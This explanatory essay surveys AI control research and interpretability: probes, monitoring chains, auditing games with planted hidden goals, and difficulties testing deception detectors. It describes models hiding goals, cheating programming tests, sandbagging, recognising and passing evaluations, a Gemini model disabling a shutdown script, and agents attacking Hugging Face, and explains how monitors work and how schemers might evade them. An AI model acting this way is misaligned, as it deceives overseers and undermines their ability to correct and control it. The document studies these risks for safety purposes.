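In the example with the 2% failure rate, a strict regulator would ignore the probe and still record 2%. If no such regulator exists and the company will use the model regardless, how often attacks really succeed matters much more. A company that gives the probe a 50% chance of working should expect it to cut successful attacks by almost half. Since probes need very little extra computation, that's a good reason to run one, even if the company can't prove that it works.

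The new forecast makes some of Redwood's other hopes less likely to be met. In 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted companies to commit to control evaluations, perhaps run by outsiders. They thought people would more easily agree on standards of evidence for these than for other approaches, and suggested that control requirements might suit regulation or an international agreement. These plans all require someone to make conservative arguments and someone else to check them. Shlegeris concluded only that black-box methods had less of an advantage than he had thought, so he may still see some value in being ready in case a government asks.

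Others at Redwood seem to share the forecast. Redwood Research's *Reading List*, last updated in July 2025, includes Greenblatt's January 2025 essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. It describes extensive safety cases as something developers would make in an ideal world.

### Probes in Redwood's later plans

By April 2025, Redwood Research's plans included probes. In *An overview of control measures*, Greenblatt listed them among the core measures, which he thought a company would very likely want in some form. He suggested probes as one way to check a model's every action quickly and with little compute, alongside monitoring by other models. Most of his discussion was still about black-box measures.

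He went into more detail that month in Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work*. He thought probes might be quite useful, and Redwood was already working on them and on methods for testing them. He also suggested using internals to detect anomalies, which might reveal that a model had suddenly started to behave differently.

Greenblatt expected the difficulty with probes to come mostly from ordinary failures to generalise, and less from models working against the probes. If he's right, researchers can make a lot of progress without a scheming model. They can train a probe on some kinds of bad behaviour, test it on other kinds, and see where it fails. Sabotage would be much harder to study this way, because a schemer could let the probe pass its tests.

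Greenblatt hadn't ruled out sabotage. Redwood Research only hoped that models couldn't control their internals well enough to do it, and he proposed research to find out. This is hard to measure because training a model to control its internals might give it an ability it didn't have before. He suggested looking at how quickly models learn the skill and how far it carries over to new situations.

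Greenblatt had also explained, in the discussion under Xu's post, how a control evaluation could account for a probe. Researchers would estimate the probe's reliability separately, then use that estimate to assess the safety of the whole set of safeguards. The result would depend partly on how many actions a model needs to cause a disaster. Suppose a probe catches only 20% of dangerous actions. A model that needs a single action will usually get past it, but a model that needs ten would escape notice only about 11% of the time if the probe's chance of catching each action were independent of the others. The 11% figure is probably too low, because a probe that has learned the wrong feature is likely to miss all ten actions for the same reason.

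He still wanted to keep arguments for white-box and black-box control separate, because the two often work for quite different reasons. He guessed that about 20% of all AI safety research should aim specifically at black-box control. So even at Redwood, the revision didn't mean giving up on the original programme.

The definition of control has changed even less. Redwood Research's web page *AI Control* still bases it on what a model can do rather than what it is inclined to do. In April 2025, Greenblatt also still thought that how a model tends to generalise should be studied separately from the red team's work.

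Redwood's published writing seems to have changed more slowly than Shlegeris's opinion. He said in his reply to Jenner that he planned to write more about white-box control soon. But as of July 2025, the Redwood Research list, which covers almost all of the group's writing on AI risk, had no title mentioning probes, interpretability or white-box control. Titles are weak evidence, though, and Greenblatt had already reported that work on probes was under way.

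Other groups kept the goal but allowed methods that use model internals. UK AISI, for example, describes control in the same worst-case terms but set up a White Box Control Team to work on it.

Even where nobody writes a safety case, black-box methods may still be easier to maintain. *The Case for White Box Control*, a forum post that gives arguments on both sides, credits Yonatan Cale with the point that a change in a model's architecture could break a probe, so the company would have to train a new one. A monitor that reads the model's code or written reasoning would probably need less attention. This could matter to a company that replaces its models every few months, although training a simple probe takes little work compared with the rest of a release.

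### What "optional" means

Control researchers treat model internals as optional, in the sense that a company's safety argument should still work if every probe is removed from it. The company can run the probes anyway, and will probably be safer than the argument shows.

In the example with the 2% failure rate, if the company's limit is 2.5%, it meets that limit without the probe, and any help from the probe is extra margin. If the limit is 1.5%, the company can meet it only by assuming that the probe has at least a 28% chance of working on a real schemer. Its case for safety then depends on interpretability, even if it calls its approach control.

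This check is less useful if Shlegeris is right about companies, because it involves deleting the probe from a written safety argument, and a company may never write one. The company may add a probe and then cut back on human review, because the probe is much cheaper and seems to do the same job. Adding a probe to a full set of safeguards is unlikely to do much harm, but replacing the reviewers with one means relying on it to detect a hidden aim in a model that nobody has caught scheming before.

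## How well internals can reveal a hidden goal

A company can sensibly rely on probes and other tools that read a model's internals only if they find what the model is hiding. Researchers have tested this by planting secret goals in models and seeing whether people or AI agents could discover them. Reading internals helped in some experiments, but simpler methods often did as well or better. None of the models had started scheming on its own.

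### Why computation may be harder to fake than words

Training directly rewards answers that people like, so a scheming model gets a lot of practice at sounding honest. It rewards the model's activations only for leading to those answers, not for looking honest. To deceive someone, the model presumably also has to represent both the truth and the false impression it means to give. An investigator who could read the activations might find both, even if the reply sounded sincere.

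Nanda told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if he were trying to escape from a locked room, he would find it much harder to fool a good brain scan than to fool someone reading his notebook over his shoulder. Investigators can look at a model's early layers, before the network has computed whether anyone is watching. A model also gets little feedback on whether it has fooled an interpretability tool, so it has little opportunity to learn how. Nanda warned that developers could lose this second advantage by training a model until its deception probe no longer detects deception. The model might stop deceiving people, or it might only represent deception in a way that is harder to study.

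Amodei hopes that internals could also help settle whether the danger is real. In April 2025 he knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by a model in real-world use. Experiments had produced deception somewhat artificially, and some people found the theoretical arguments compelling while others found them laughable. He thought that catching a model in the middle of deceptive reasoning would give both sides better evidence to debate. A control researcher in an online discussion of Nanda's views doubted that evidence from internals would convince other people that a model was deceptive.

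Early attempts to interpret language models looked at single neurons, each of which contributes one number to the activations. Most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and it lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Anthropic and others made more progress with the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Training rewards it for using few entries and for rebuilding the original activation accurately. Researchers call these entries features, and ideally each one corresponds to something a person would recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, including subtle ones such as a feature for hedging or hesitating.

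Researchers can turn a feature up or down to check what it does. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how features trigger one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to trigger Austin. An auditor who could do this for a whole model could look for a feature that represents deceiving the user and find out what triggers it. Amodei would use his MRI scan for AI to diagnose a problem, then again to check whether further training had fixed it.

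Nobody can scan a whole model yet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million features would cover at most 3% of them.

### Nanda's charge of a double standard

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even that it was the only one. In May 2025 he argued against both beliefs, though he acknowledged that Amodei had never claimed it was the only path. Nanda objects that people reject behavioural tests because a clever model could fool them, then turn to interpretability without asking whether its problems are just as serious.

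Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and researchers can misread what they do find. Since nobody knows for certain what is going on inside a large model, it is also hard to tell whether a new tool is better than the old one.

He gave Wiblin an example of how a good experiment can mislead. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced the old fact. But if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would also say Rome. The edit seems to have boosted "Rome" so strongly that it overrode other answers, while leaving the original fact in place. A developer who tried to remove dangerous knowledge this way might only hide it.

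Showing that a model has no hidden goal is even harder than finding one. Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90% or even 99% of a model, the deception could be in the rest. Nanda believes that networks combine some clean, readable structure with many special cases and partly learned patterns. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he can't be sure. He is more optimistic about using internals to find misalignment than to rule it out, partly because investigators can check a suspicion by other means.

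Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural testing to reach that level for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without a major breakthrough. He told 80,000 Hours that, without one, guaranteeing that a network isn't deceptive would be like guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He thinks a breakthrough is possible because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people wouldn't.

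This is a strong objection to anyone who expects proof from interpretability. It applies less to Amodei, who asks for a high probability rather than certainty and describes every improvement as useful in itself. Nanda has a similar but more modest aim, which is to find deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" and then make detection as reliable as possible. The two men differ more over how far the science can go.

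Nanda also thinks an unreliable tool is worth having if it makes different mistakes from the other safeguards. If a behavioural test and a probe each miss half of all scheming models for unrelated reasons, together they miss only a quarter, but the probe adds nothing if it misses the same models as the test.

### How much of a model someone would have to understand

Nanda asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. One commenter replied that they might not need to inspect the remainder at all. If they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. This would exclude any deception in the other 0.1%, and the part they ran might still be good enough to automate research or supervise other models.

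The proposal is clever because it doesn't require researchers to prove a negative. A model that schemes only rarely would be almost as useful for everyday work without the part responsible, so researchers wouldn't have to find that part. They would only have to check that what remained was useful.

Another participant agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than roughly 20% to 50% of what it was meant to explain, even though researchers had tried to explain only tiny parts of models. By that estimate, nobody has understood even a small part of a model as well as the proposal requires.

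In a further reply, one commenter questioned what "understand" means here. A sparse autoencoder may appear to translate an activation into a short list of concepts, but the exact strength of each feature could carry information that its label leaves out, and some labels are probably slightly wrong. Someone who ran only the translated part could therefore be running things they hadn't understood. Many small rules that each make sense might also combine in unforeseen ways. The commenter accepted that a stricter definition of understanding could fix some of these problems, and was mainly worried about whether the whole idea was feasible.

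One commenter argued that examining a model's internals could have a larger advantage over questioning it in commercial products than in experiments. Some simple black-box methods, such as asking a model about its goals, have worked surprisingly well in experiments. But researchers put much less effort into how a test model presents itself than companies put into a commercial chatbot, whose training may teach it to say nice things very convincingly. A reply pointed out that control researchers usually assume that such questioning fails.

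### Hunting for planted goals

In the best-known test of whether investigators can find a hidden goal, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and then trained it to conceal that objective. The objective was related to reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

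Only some of the teams could use sparse autoencoders. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with the tool won easily. Its one member in New York finished before his colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work, so those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well. Nanda finds the result inspiring because it's very close to what he wants from interpretability. But the comparison is hard to interpret with only a handful of teams, since the winner may simply have been a very good investigator.

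Nanda's team added a more serious caveat in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The investigators also had a dataset containing a few obviously suspicious documents from the model's training, and some of the successful solutions amounted to a "fancy semantic search" for those documents. If a model developed a secret goal that nobody intended, there might be no such documents to find. The team still thought the experiment had taught the field something real about identifying hidden goals.

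People can also play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent that could investigate many models repeatedly. They built 56 target models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

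The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Some models learned it from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again to hide it. One version of this training had the models imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The other also penalised answers that did, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

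The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always write the target's instructions and chat with it, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of target and tool, or 896 per tool.

With chat alone, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. The most successful tools were black-box ones in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the target. The best of these had the target continue plain text, outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two others reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat.

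Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five white-box tools, including a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's activations in words). On average, these tools helped with only one of the four kinds of target.

| How the target learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
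| Documents describing it | Imitating discreet answers | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Imitating discreet answers | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents describing it | Penalties for confessing as well | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Penalties for confessing as well | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

A tool can lower the success rate by distracting the investigator. One of the five tools shifted the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty. The targets then often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, the investigator followed those false leads, and overall success fell to 22.3%. In other cases the tool produced the right clue, but the investigator missed its importance. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse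 autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Internals did reveal some behaviours that chat usually missed. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific legislation came up. In 16 attempts on the easiest version of that model, the investigator found the behaviour once by chatting, 8 times with the sparse autoencoder and 14 times with the activation oracle. Two of the best black-box tools found it 15 times. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. A black-box tool that made the target write the user's side of the conversation exposed the flattery in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another, because the imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

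These results weaken the claim that internals are the best place to look for a hidden goal, at least with current tools and a fairly basic investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between what a tool shows and what an agent infers from it may narrow as agents improve. Their main experiments also used only one base model.

The implications for scheming are less clear. The best black-box tools work by getting a target to reveal its hidden behaviour, and a capable schemer would probably be more careful than a model that has learned only not to confess. In a separate auditing game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify the models that were sandbagging. But planted behaviours may also make the white-box tools look better than they are. As Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a network, while a goal that emerged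 during ordinary training might be more spread out. They don't know which of their four kinds of target is most like a future frontier model. On the hardest kind, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Even the 58% figure overstates how well the investigator would do in a real audit. It counts an investigation as a success if one guess in ten is right, and a company would still have to work out which one. Every target also had a hidden goal, so the benchmark can't show how often the investigator would report a hidden goal in a model that has none.

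### Sparse autoencoders and the pragmatic turn

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of target in these tests, which probably didn't surprise Nanda's team. Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping for a method that would make any activation readable. The team judged its progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders could rebuild activations from a few features. It later considered this a mistake because, although a perfect score would have been wonderful, the researchers couldn't tell whether a slightly better one let them do anything useful.

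The team learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. Another group found that the autoencoders helped detect personal information in text, but they were outperformed when all the text was in English.

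Ordinary probes did much better than the team had expected. In one comparison, the researchers gave a model harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round its refusals. They tested whether probes could recognise these requests when the type of jailbreak was new. When 80,000 Hours asked about a figure of 99.9% for the simplest probes, Nanda said it was technically true but would impress people more than it should.

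The result supports part of the case for using internals. The jailbroken model often helped with the request, so its behaviour gave no sign that it had recognised the harm. But its activations still represented the request as harmful, and a simple probe could detect this. Nanda cautions that the probe detected a harmful request from a user, not a harmful intention in the model. No one had seriously tried to defeat the probe either, whereas people have tried for years to defeat refusals. A probe for scheming would have to find something that the model itself was trying to conceal.

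The team still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about. If researchers already know what they want to find, the team thinks they are better off collecting examples of it and using a simpler method. It moved effort away from autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

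Nanda draws the same lesson from an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being in a test. When the team subtracted that direction while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this comparison of two prompts.

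The 8% figure needs careful interpretation because the subtracted direction might have included something related to misbehaviour as well as the awareness of being in a test. If so, the intervention could have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. Google DeepMind doesn't think that happened, but says researchers should check for it. If the team is right, using the model's internals made a behavioural test informative again, even though nobody had found a hidden goal inside the model or understood much about how it worked.

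By December 2025 the team had replaced reverse-engineering with a more practical approach. The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a proxy task on current models, and measures whether a method helps. It tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use internals.

Researchers can sometimes explain behaviour that suggests a hidden goal without examining a model's internals. In one investigation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment that was due to shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown, which looked like a hidden aim of preserving itself. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about which instruction came first. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied.

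Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, says it no longer believes that working with internals is inherently more rigorous than using black-box methods. This is a significant concession to those who prefer black-box methods. But the team had been disappointed by its own progress and other people's, and it prioritises work likely to pay off within two to five years. It says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment.

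Some researchers regret the change. One critic argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that hardly anyone can explain in advance how a breakthrough will be useful. The team accepts that some of the field should do this kind of open-ended research. Eight months earlier, Amodei had looked at much the same science and felt that researchers were on the verge of cracking interpretability "in a big way".

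### Why nobody can properly test a deception probe

Simple probes work so well on harmful requests that the obvious next step is to build one for deception, as Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill of Apollo Research and colleagues did in 2025. To test such a probe, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field lacks such examples.

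The deception that matters most for safety is strategic, meaning the model tries to create a false belief in someone to get something done. Plenty of misleading behaviour is simpler. A dog may whine at the door as though it needs the toilet and then run off to play. It might understand that it is fooling its owner, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. Someone could find out which by watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously suspicious.

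Models present the same puzzle. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It is probably just producing the response it learned for that name, rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second model that made the decisions. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The first model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This might have been a plan to get round the monitor, or just a habit. Smith and colleagues suspect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they say finding out would take further experiments.

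If a probe missed this model, nobody could be sure whether the probe had failed. A probe could also detect every trained habit of this kind and still miss real scheming, because the two may look quite different in the activations.

Role-play causes a similar problem. Most models are reluctant to deceive people, so researchers often put them in a story that calls for it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a model play a trading bot called Alpha, which receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. When the model denies it, the character has lied, but the model may be doing something closer to acting, and an actor who lies on stage isn't trying to fool the audience.

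Smith and colleagues found signs of this with a widely used set of honesty tests called MASK. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure site has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a novel. When the researchers asked several Google models whether they would expect such instructions in real use, the models mostly found them much less plausible than instructions from real software. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this suspicion, so the guesses don't prove that the model had realized the story was made up when it first answered.

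A model that gives a false answer may not be lying. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then asked about its identity. A test that assumes Gemini knows its own name would count "I am Qwen" as a lie. But Gemini was very hard to persuade that it wasn't Qwen. The effect wasn't the same when the instructions told it only to pretend to be Qwen, which suggests that the original instructions had changed what it took to be true. If so, a probe that detected no lie would be correct, but the test would mark it wrong.

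One of several promising ways around these problems is to try to detect any statement that a model represents as false, whether or not the model means to mislead anyone. Examples of such statements are much easier to produce than examples of strategic deception. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, and decide whether a line spoken in a story counts as false.

Researchers could also label a response deceptive when the model's chain of thought contains a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models. But every deceptive example then includes a written plan, so a probe could score very well in testing just by recognising text about deception. Such a probe might fail on a model that never wrote its plan down, which is when a company would need it most.

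Training models to deceive doesn't remove the difficulty either, because researchers still have to decide what such a model believes and whether it has a motive. A probe trained on simple cases may well generalise to strategic ones, as has often happened in machine learning. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but point out that nobody can check it without strategic cases to test the probe on.

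They don't count any of this as a special weakness of interpretability. A black-box lie detector that asks follow-up questions needs the same labelled examples. But the problem is worse for any detector than for a control evaluation, because a red team can show that an attack works without first settling what a model believes. Redwood's original exclusion rule gave probes no credit, partly because of this gap between the examples researchers can make and the schemers they worry about.

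### What a clean reading is worth

A worked example shows how much depends on the missing test. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is scheming. It has a detector that catches 80% of schemers and wrongly flags 5% of other models. Imagine 1,000 such models, 100 of them scheming. The detector flags 80 of those 100 and misses 20. It also flags 45 of the other 900 and clears 855.

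If the company's model gets a clean reading, it is one of 875 models, 20 of which are scheming, so the chance that it is scheming falls from 10% to 2.3%. If the detector flags it, it is one of 125 models, 80 of which are scheming, so the chance rises to 64%.

Suppose instead that the 80% detection rate came from tests on planted deception, and that the detector catches only 20% of real schemers, flagging 20 and missing 80. A model with a clean reading would then have an 8.6% chance of scheming, barely below the company's initial 10% estimate, while a flagged model would have a 31% chance. If the detector caught only 5% of schemers, the same rate at which it flags innocent models, its readings would carry no information about whether a model was scheming.

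The company would see the same clean reading in each case, so it couldn't use the reading to decide which figure to believe. It can roughly estimate the false alarm rate by running the detector on models too weak to scheme, although stronger models might behave differently. It has no comparable way to estimate the catch rate, since nobody has measured how often any detector catches real schemers, and without that rate it can't tell how much a clean reading should reassure it.

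The error carries over into the rest of the company's safety argument. If its other safeguards would stop 90% of schemers, a clean reading seems to leave a combined risk of 0.23%, but with the lower catch rate the risk is 0.86%, almost four times as high. Both figures would be too low if schemers that evade the detector are also better than other schemers at evading the remaining safeguards, which may well be the case.

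Even a flag from the poor detector triples the probability that the model is scheming, so investigators would have good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the detector.

The most direct way to measure how often a detector catches scheming models would be to run it on models that other safeguards had already caught scheming. Control could supply those cases, since catching schemers is one of its aims. But the first models caught would probably be the clumsier schemers, so a detector that recognised all of them might still miss the ones nobody had caught.

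## How the control assumption changes which research comes first

If developers have to plan for a model that may be scheming, some kinds of research become more urgent and others can wait. A simple formula helps to compare them:

Risk from scheming = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe given scheming)

Here P stands for probability. Alignment research mainly tries to lower the first factor, and control research the second.

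As a hypothetical example, if a model has a 20% chance of scheming, and a scheming model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 2%. Halving either factor lowers the risk to 1%, even though one factor is twice as large as the other. The formula therefore can't show whether alignment or control should come first without an estimate of how hard each factor is to reduce.

Redwood Research's case for control is largely an estimate of this kind. In 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued that companies could lower the second factor without a scientific breakthrough, and could keep testing their safeguards and fixing weaknesses. Greenblatt and Shlegeris knew of no technique that would show whether the first factor had fallen.

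Someone who accepts all of this may still not want every researcher to work on control, because the easiest improvements usually come first. Suppose one team can halve either factor, but a second team working on the same factor can remove only a quarter of what is left. Two control teams would cut the 2% risk to 0.75%, while one team on each factor would cut it to 0.5%.

### Adding the systems that control cannot hold

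So far the example includes only models that control might contain. Redwood expects control to fail once models are far beyond human ability, and those later models add risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company builds one before anyone has better safety methods. If that model has a 20% chance of scheming, and nothing would stop it if it did, it adds two percentage points of risk, for a total of about 4%.

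Control that halves the early risk still saves one point. But research that makes scheming less likely in every generation of models reduces both risks, so it needs only a 25% cut to save as much. Lowering the chance of scheming from 20% to 15% removes half a point from the early risk and half a point from the later one. The larger the later risk, the less alignment research has to achieve:

| Risk from later systems | Total risk | Cut in P(scheming) that saves one point |
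|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50% |
| 2 points | 4% | 25% |
| 6 points | 8% | 12.5% |
| 18 points | 20% | 5% |

This comparison favors alignment research in one respect, because it assumes that methods that work on early models will also work on much more capable ones. If they don't, alignment research again needs to achieve the full 50% cut.

It also assumes, ungenerously, that control does nothing to make later systems safer. Redwood hopes that controlled models will do much of the safety research those systems need. If their work removed half of the later risk in the 4% example, control would reduce risk by two percentage points instead of one, and alignment research would need to cut risk by 50% to match it. People who agree about how well the safeguards work can therefore disagree about priorities because they expect different things from controlled models' research.

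### What becomes more urgent

Measuring capabilities becomes a higher priority because control arguments depend on what a model can do. Companies particularly need measurement methods that still work when a model deliberately underperforms.

Oversight research also becomes a higher priority, provided that the oversight still works when the model is hostile. Researchers already study scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work they couldn't easily check alone, for example by having two models debate it. Redwood Research thinks many of these techniques would be useful for control, but researchers would have to adapt them for models that cooperate to deceive the reviewer.

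Control can require more than robust oversight, though Greenblatt and Shlegeris say people often equate the two. If reliable checks are slow and expensive, a company can apply them to only a small share of a model's actions, and the harm might come from a few actions or a short burst of them. The company therefore also needs cheap automated monitoring to decide which actions to check more closely.

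In Redwood's control experiments with code, people could audit only 2% of what the untrusted model wrote, so a weaker, trusted model rated how suspicious each piece looked and sent them the most suspicious 2%. In one version, the researchers also replaced the next 8% with the trusted model's own solutions. This made the system safer without more human work, though the weaker model's solutions would presumably be worse on average.

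Shlegeris described a longer chain of checks to 80,000 Hours. A monitor looks at every action and passes the most suspicious ones to a more expensive process. That process may pass some of them to a person, who may call in the safety team. With 100,000 copies of a model at work, people would see only a tiny fraction of the actions, so a better monitor would make their time much more valuable.

Some oversight problems can be solved without better oversight. A company can keep its strongest model away from work that is hard to check, give it fewer permissions, or divide a task so that no copy has all the information it would need to do damage. Each measure makes the model less useful, so control researchers want to know which restrictions add the most safety for the smallest loss of usefulness.

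Keeping a model's reasoning readable matters more as well. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry that future models might reason at length, or exchange memories, in a form people can't read, and they count this among the main reasons early useful models might be uncontrollable. Such a model could plan an attack more cleverly than the red team expects, and researchers would find it harder to measure its skills. But control requires much less than full interpretability. The written reasoning doesn't have to explain everything the model computes, as long as readers would notice if the model used it for lengthy planning about something else.

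Control researchers also give priority to methods that companies could use soon. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested that companies practise control on models like GPT-4 by pretending that these models could scheme. Such models are weak enough that controlling them would take few resources, and the company would learn how to do it before it had to. Xu adds that control work might be easier than alignment work to do in a hurry and to hand over to AI systems.

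A commenter on the forum essay *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* similarly argues that when a dangerous model arrives, researchers can test their safeguards on that model, in the setting where the company will use it. The commenter sees much of today's control research as preparation for those tests. Such tests would also partly answer the worry that results from today's models won't apply to later ones.

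### What can wait

Proving that a model has no hidden goal becomes a lower priority, at least while the proof has to come from behaviour. The model in the earlier example had a 20% chance of scheming. If a schemer would pass a test as often as an aligned model, a pass leaves the estimate at 20%. If aligned models always pass and schemers fail 10% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 18%.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, treats this as a problem of identifiability: whether the available evidence could distinguish one explanation from another. He observes that evaluators often take a model's compliance on a limited set of tests as evidence of underlying alignment, but rarely analyse that inference. More tests don't help if an aligned model and a scheming one would behave the same way in all of them.

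Examining a model's internals might provide the missing evidence, but only if the method catches most scheming models. In a post about developers' pre-release alignment assessments, Redwood Research borrows a framework from METR in which a model is dangerous only if it has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. An assessment is evidence that a model lacks the motive only if the model is unable to evade detection and its training hasn't accidentally hidden the misbehaviour without removing it.

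So even an argument about a model's motives depends partly on what the model can do, which gives alignment researchers their own reason to want better capability tests.

Methods that rely on how a model generalises also become a lower priority, for the same reason that Redwood Research's first evaluations gave no credit to probes. In weak-to-strong generalisation, for example, a strong model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker supervisor. Researchers hope it will learn what the supervisor meant rather than copy its mistakes, but a schemer might behave well on the training examples and differently elsewhere. Redwood thinks scalable oversight's smaller reliance on generalisation should count in its favour when it competes with such methods.

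The ranking applies only to scheming. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think it's reasonable to work on methods that a schemer could defeat, because models can cause harm in other ways, but they want researchers to be clear about the assumption. *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that most of the danger comes from other failures, and someone who agrees would rank the topics differently.

Shlegeris has a more practical complaint about research that only measures misalignment. He told 80,000 Hours that he is in favour of it, but that people often have no plan for what to do with the answer. If the risk turns out to be very low, the company can go ahead. If the answer is "maybe" or "yes", many people seem to expect a long pause, which he thinks is extremely unlikely. The company might have more careless competitors, governments might have failed to agree on a slowdown, or models that had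 already escaped might make it dangerous for one company to stop using its own. In all of these cases, the company would need a way to use a model it didn't trust.

### Why the evidence may have to be behavioural

The second reason for ranking some work on internals lower is that its findings may not persuade a company to take strong action, such as withdrawing a scheming model. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Greenblatt argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to be enough.

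Greenblatt imagines that researchers have trained a tool to report honestly what a model expects to happen. The tool reports that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is probably no accident, but nobody can see how the action would cause harm, even after someone explains it. Greenblatt doubts that the report would convince the people who matter, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool, which he considers unlikely. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that gives suspiciously high readings whenever the model sees a fake chance to escape.

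On Greenblatt's view, catching a model in the middle of deceptive reasoning, as Amodei hopes to do, could still persuade people if the reasoning also predicted what the model did next. Researchers could then show people the behaviour and use the model's internals to help explain it. Greenblatt doesn't claim that good behavioural evidence would always be enough to persuade them.

How often a company acts on warnings can change which of two detection methods looks better. Suppose one method reads a model's internals and catches 60% of scheming models in time, but the company acts on only a third of its warnings. Another catches just 30% in time, but its evidence is behaviour that anyone can understand, and the company acts on nine in ten of its warnings. The first method prevents 20% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and the second prevents 27%. These numbers are invented, and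 no one has measured how companies respond to each kind of evidence.

OpenAI's pause in training after its agents attacked Hugging Face loosely fits Greenblatt's argument, because outsiders could recognise the attack as serious. But the comparison is incomplete, because there is no similar case in which a company's only evidence was a worrying probe reading.

Greenblatt still sees several uses for a model's internals. For example, researchers who suspect a model is misaligned could use them to find an input that makes it do something obviously terrible, which they could then show to others as evidence. He warns against searching too hard, because with enough effort researchers might be able to make any model look misaligned. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to using internals this way, though a sceptic could blame the misbehaviour on the altered activations.

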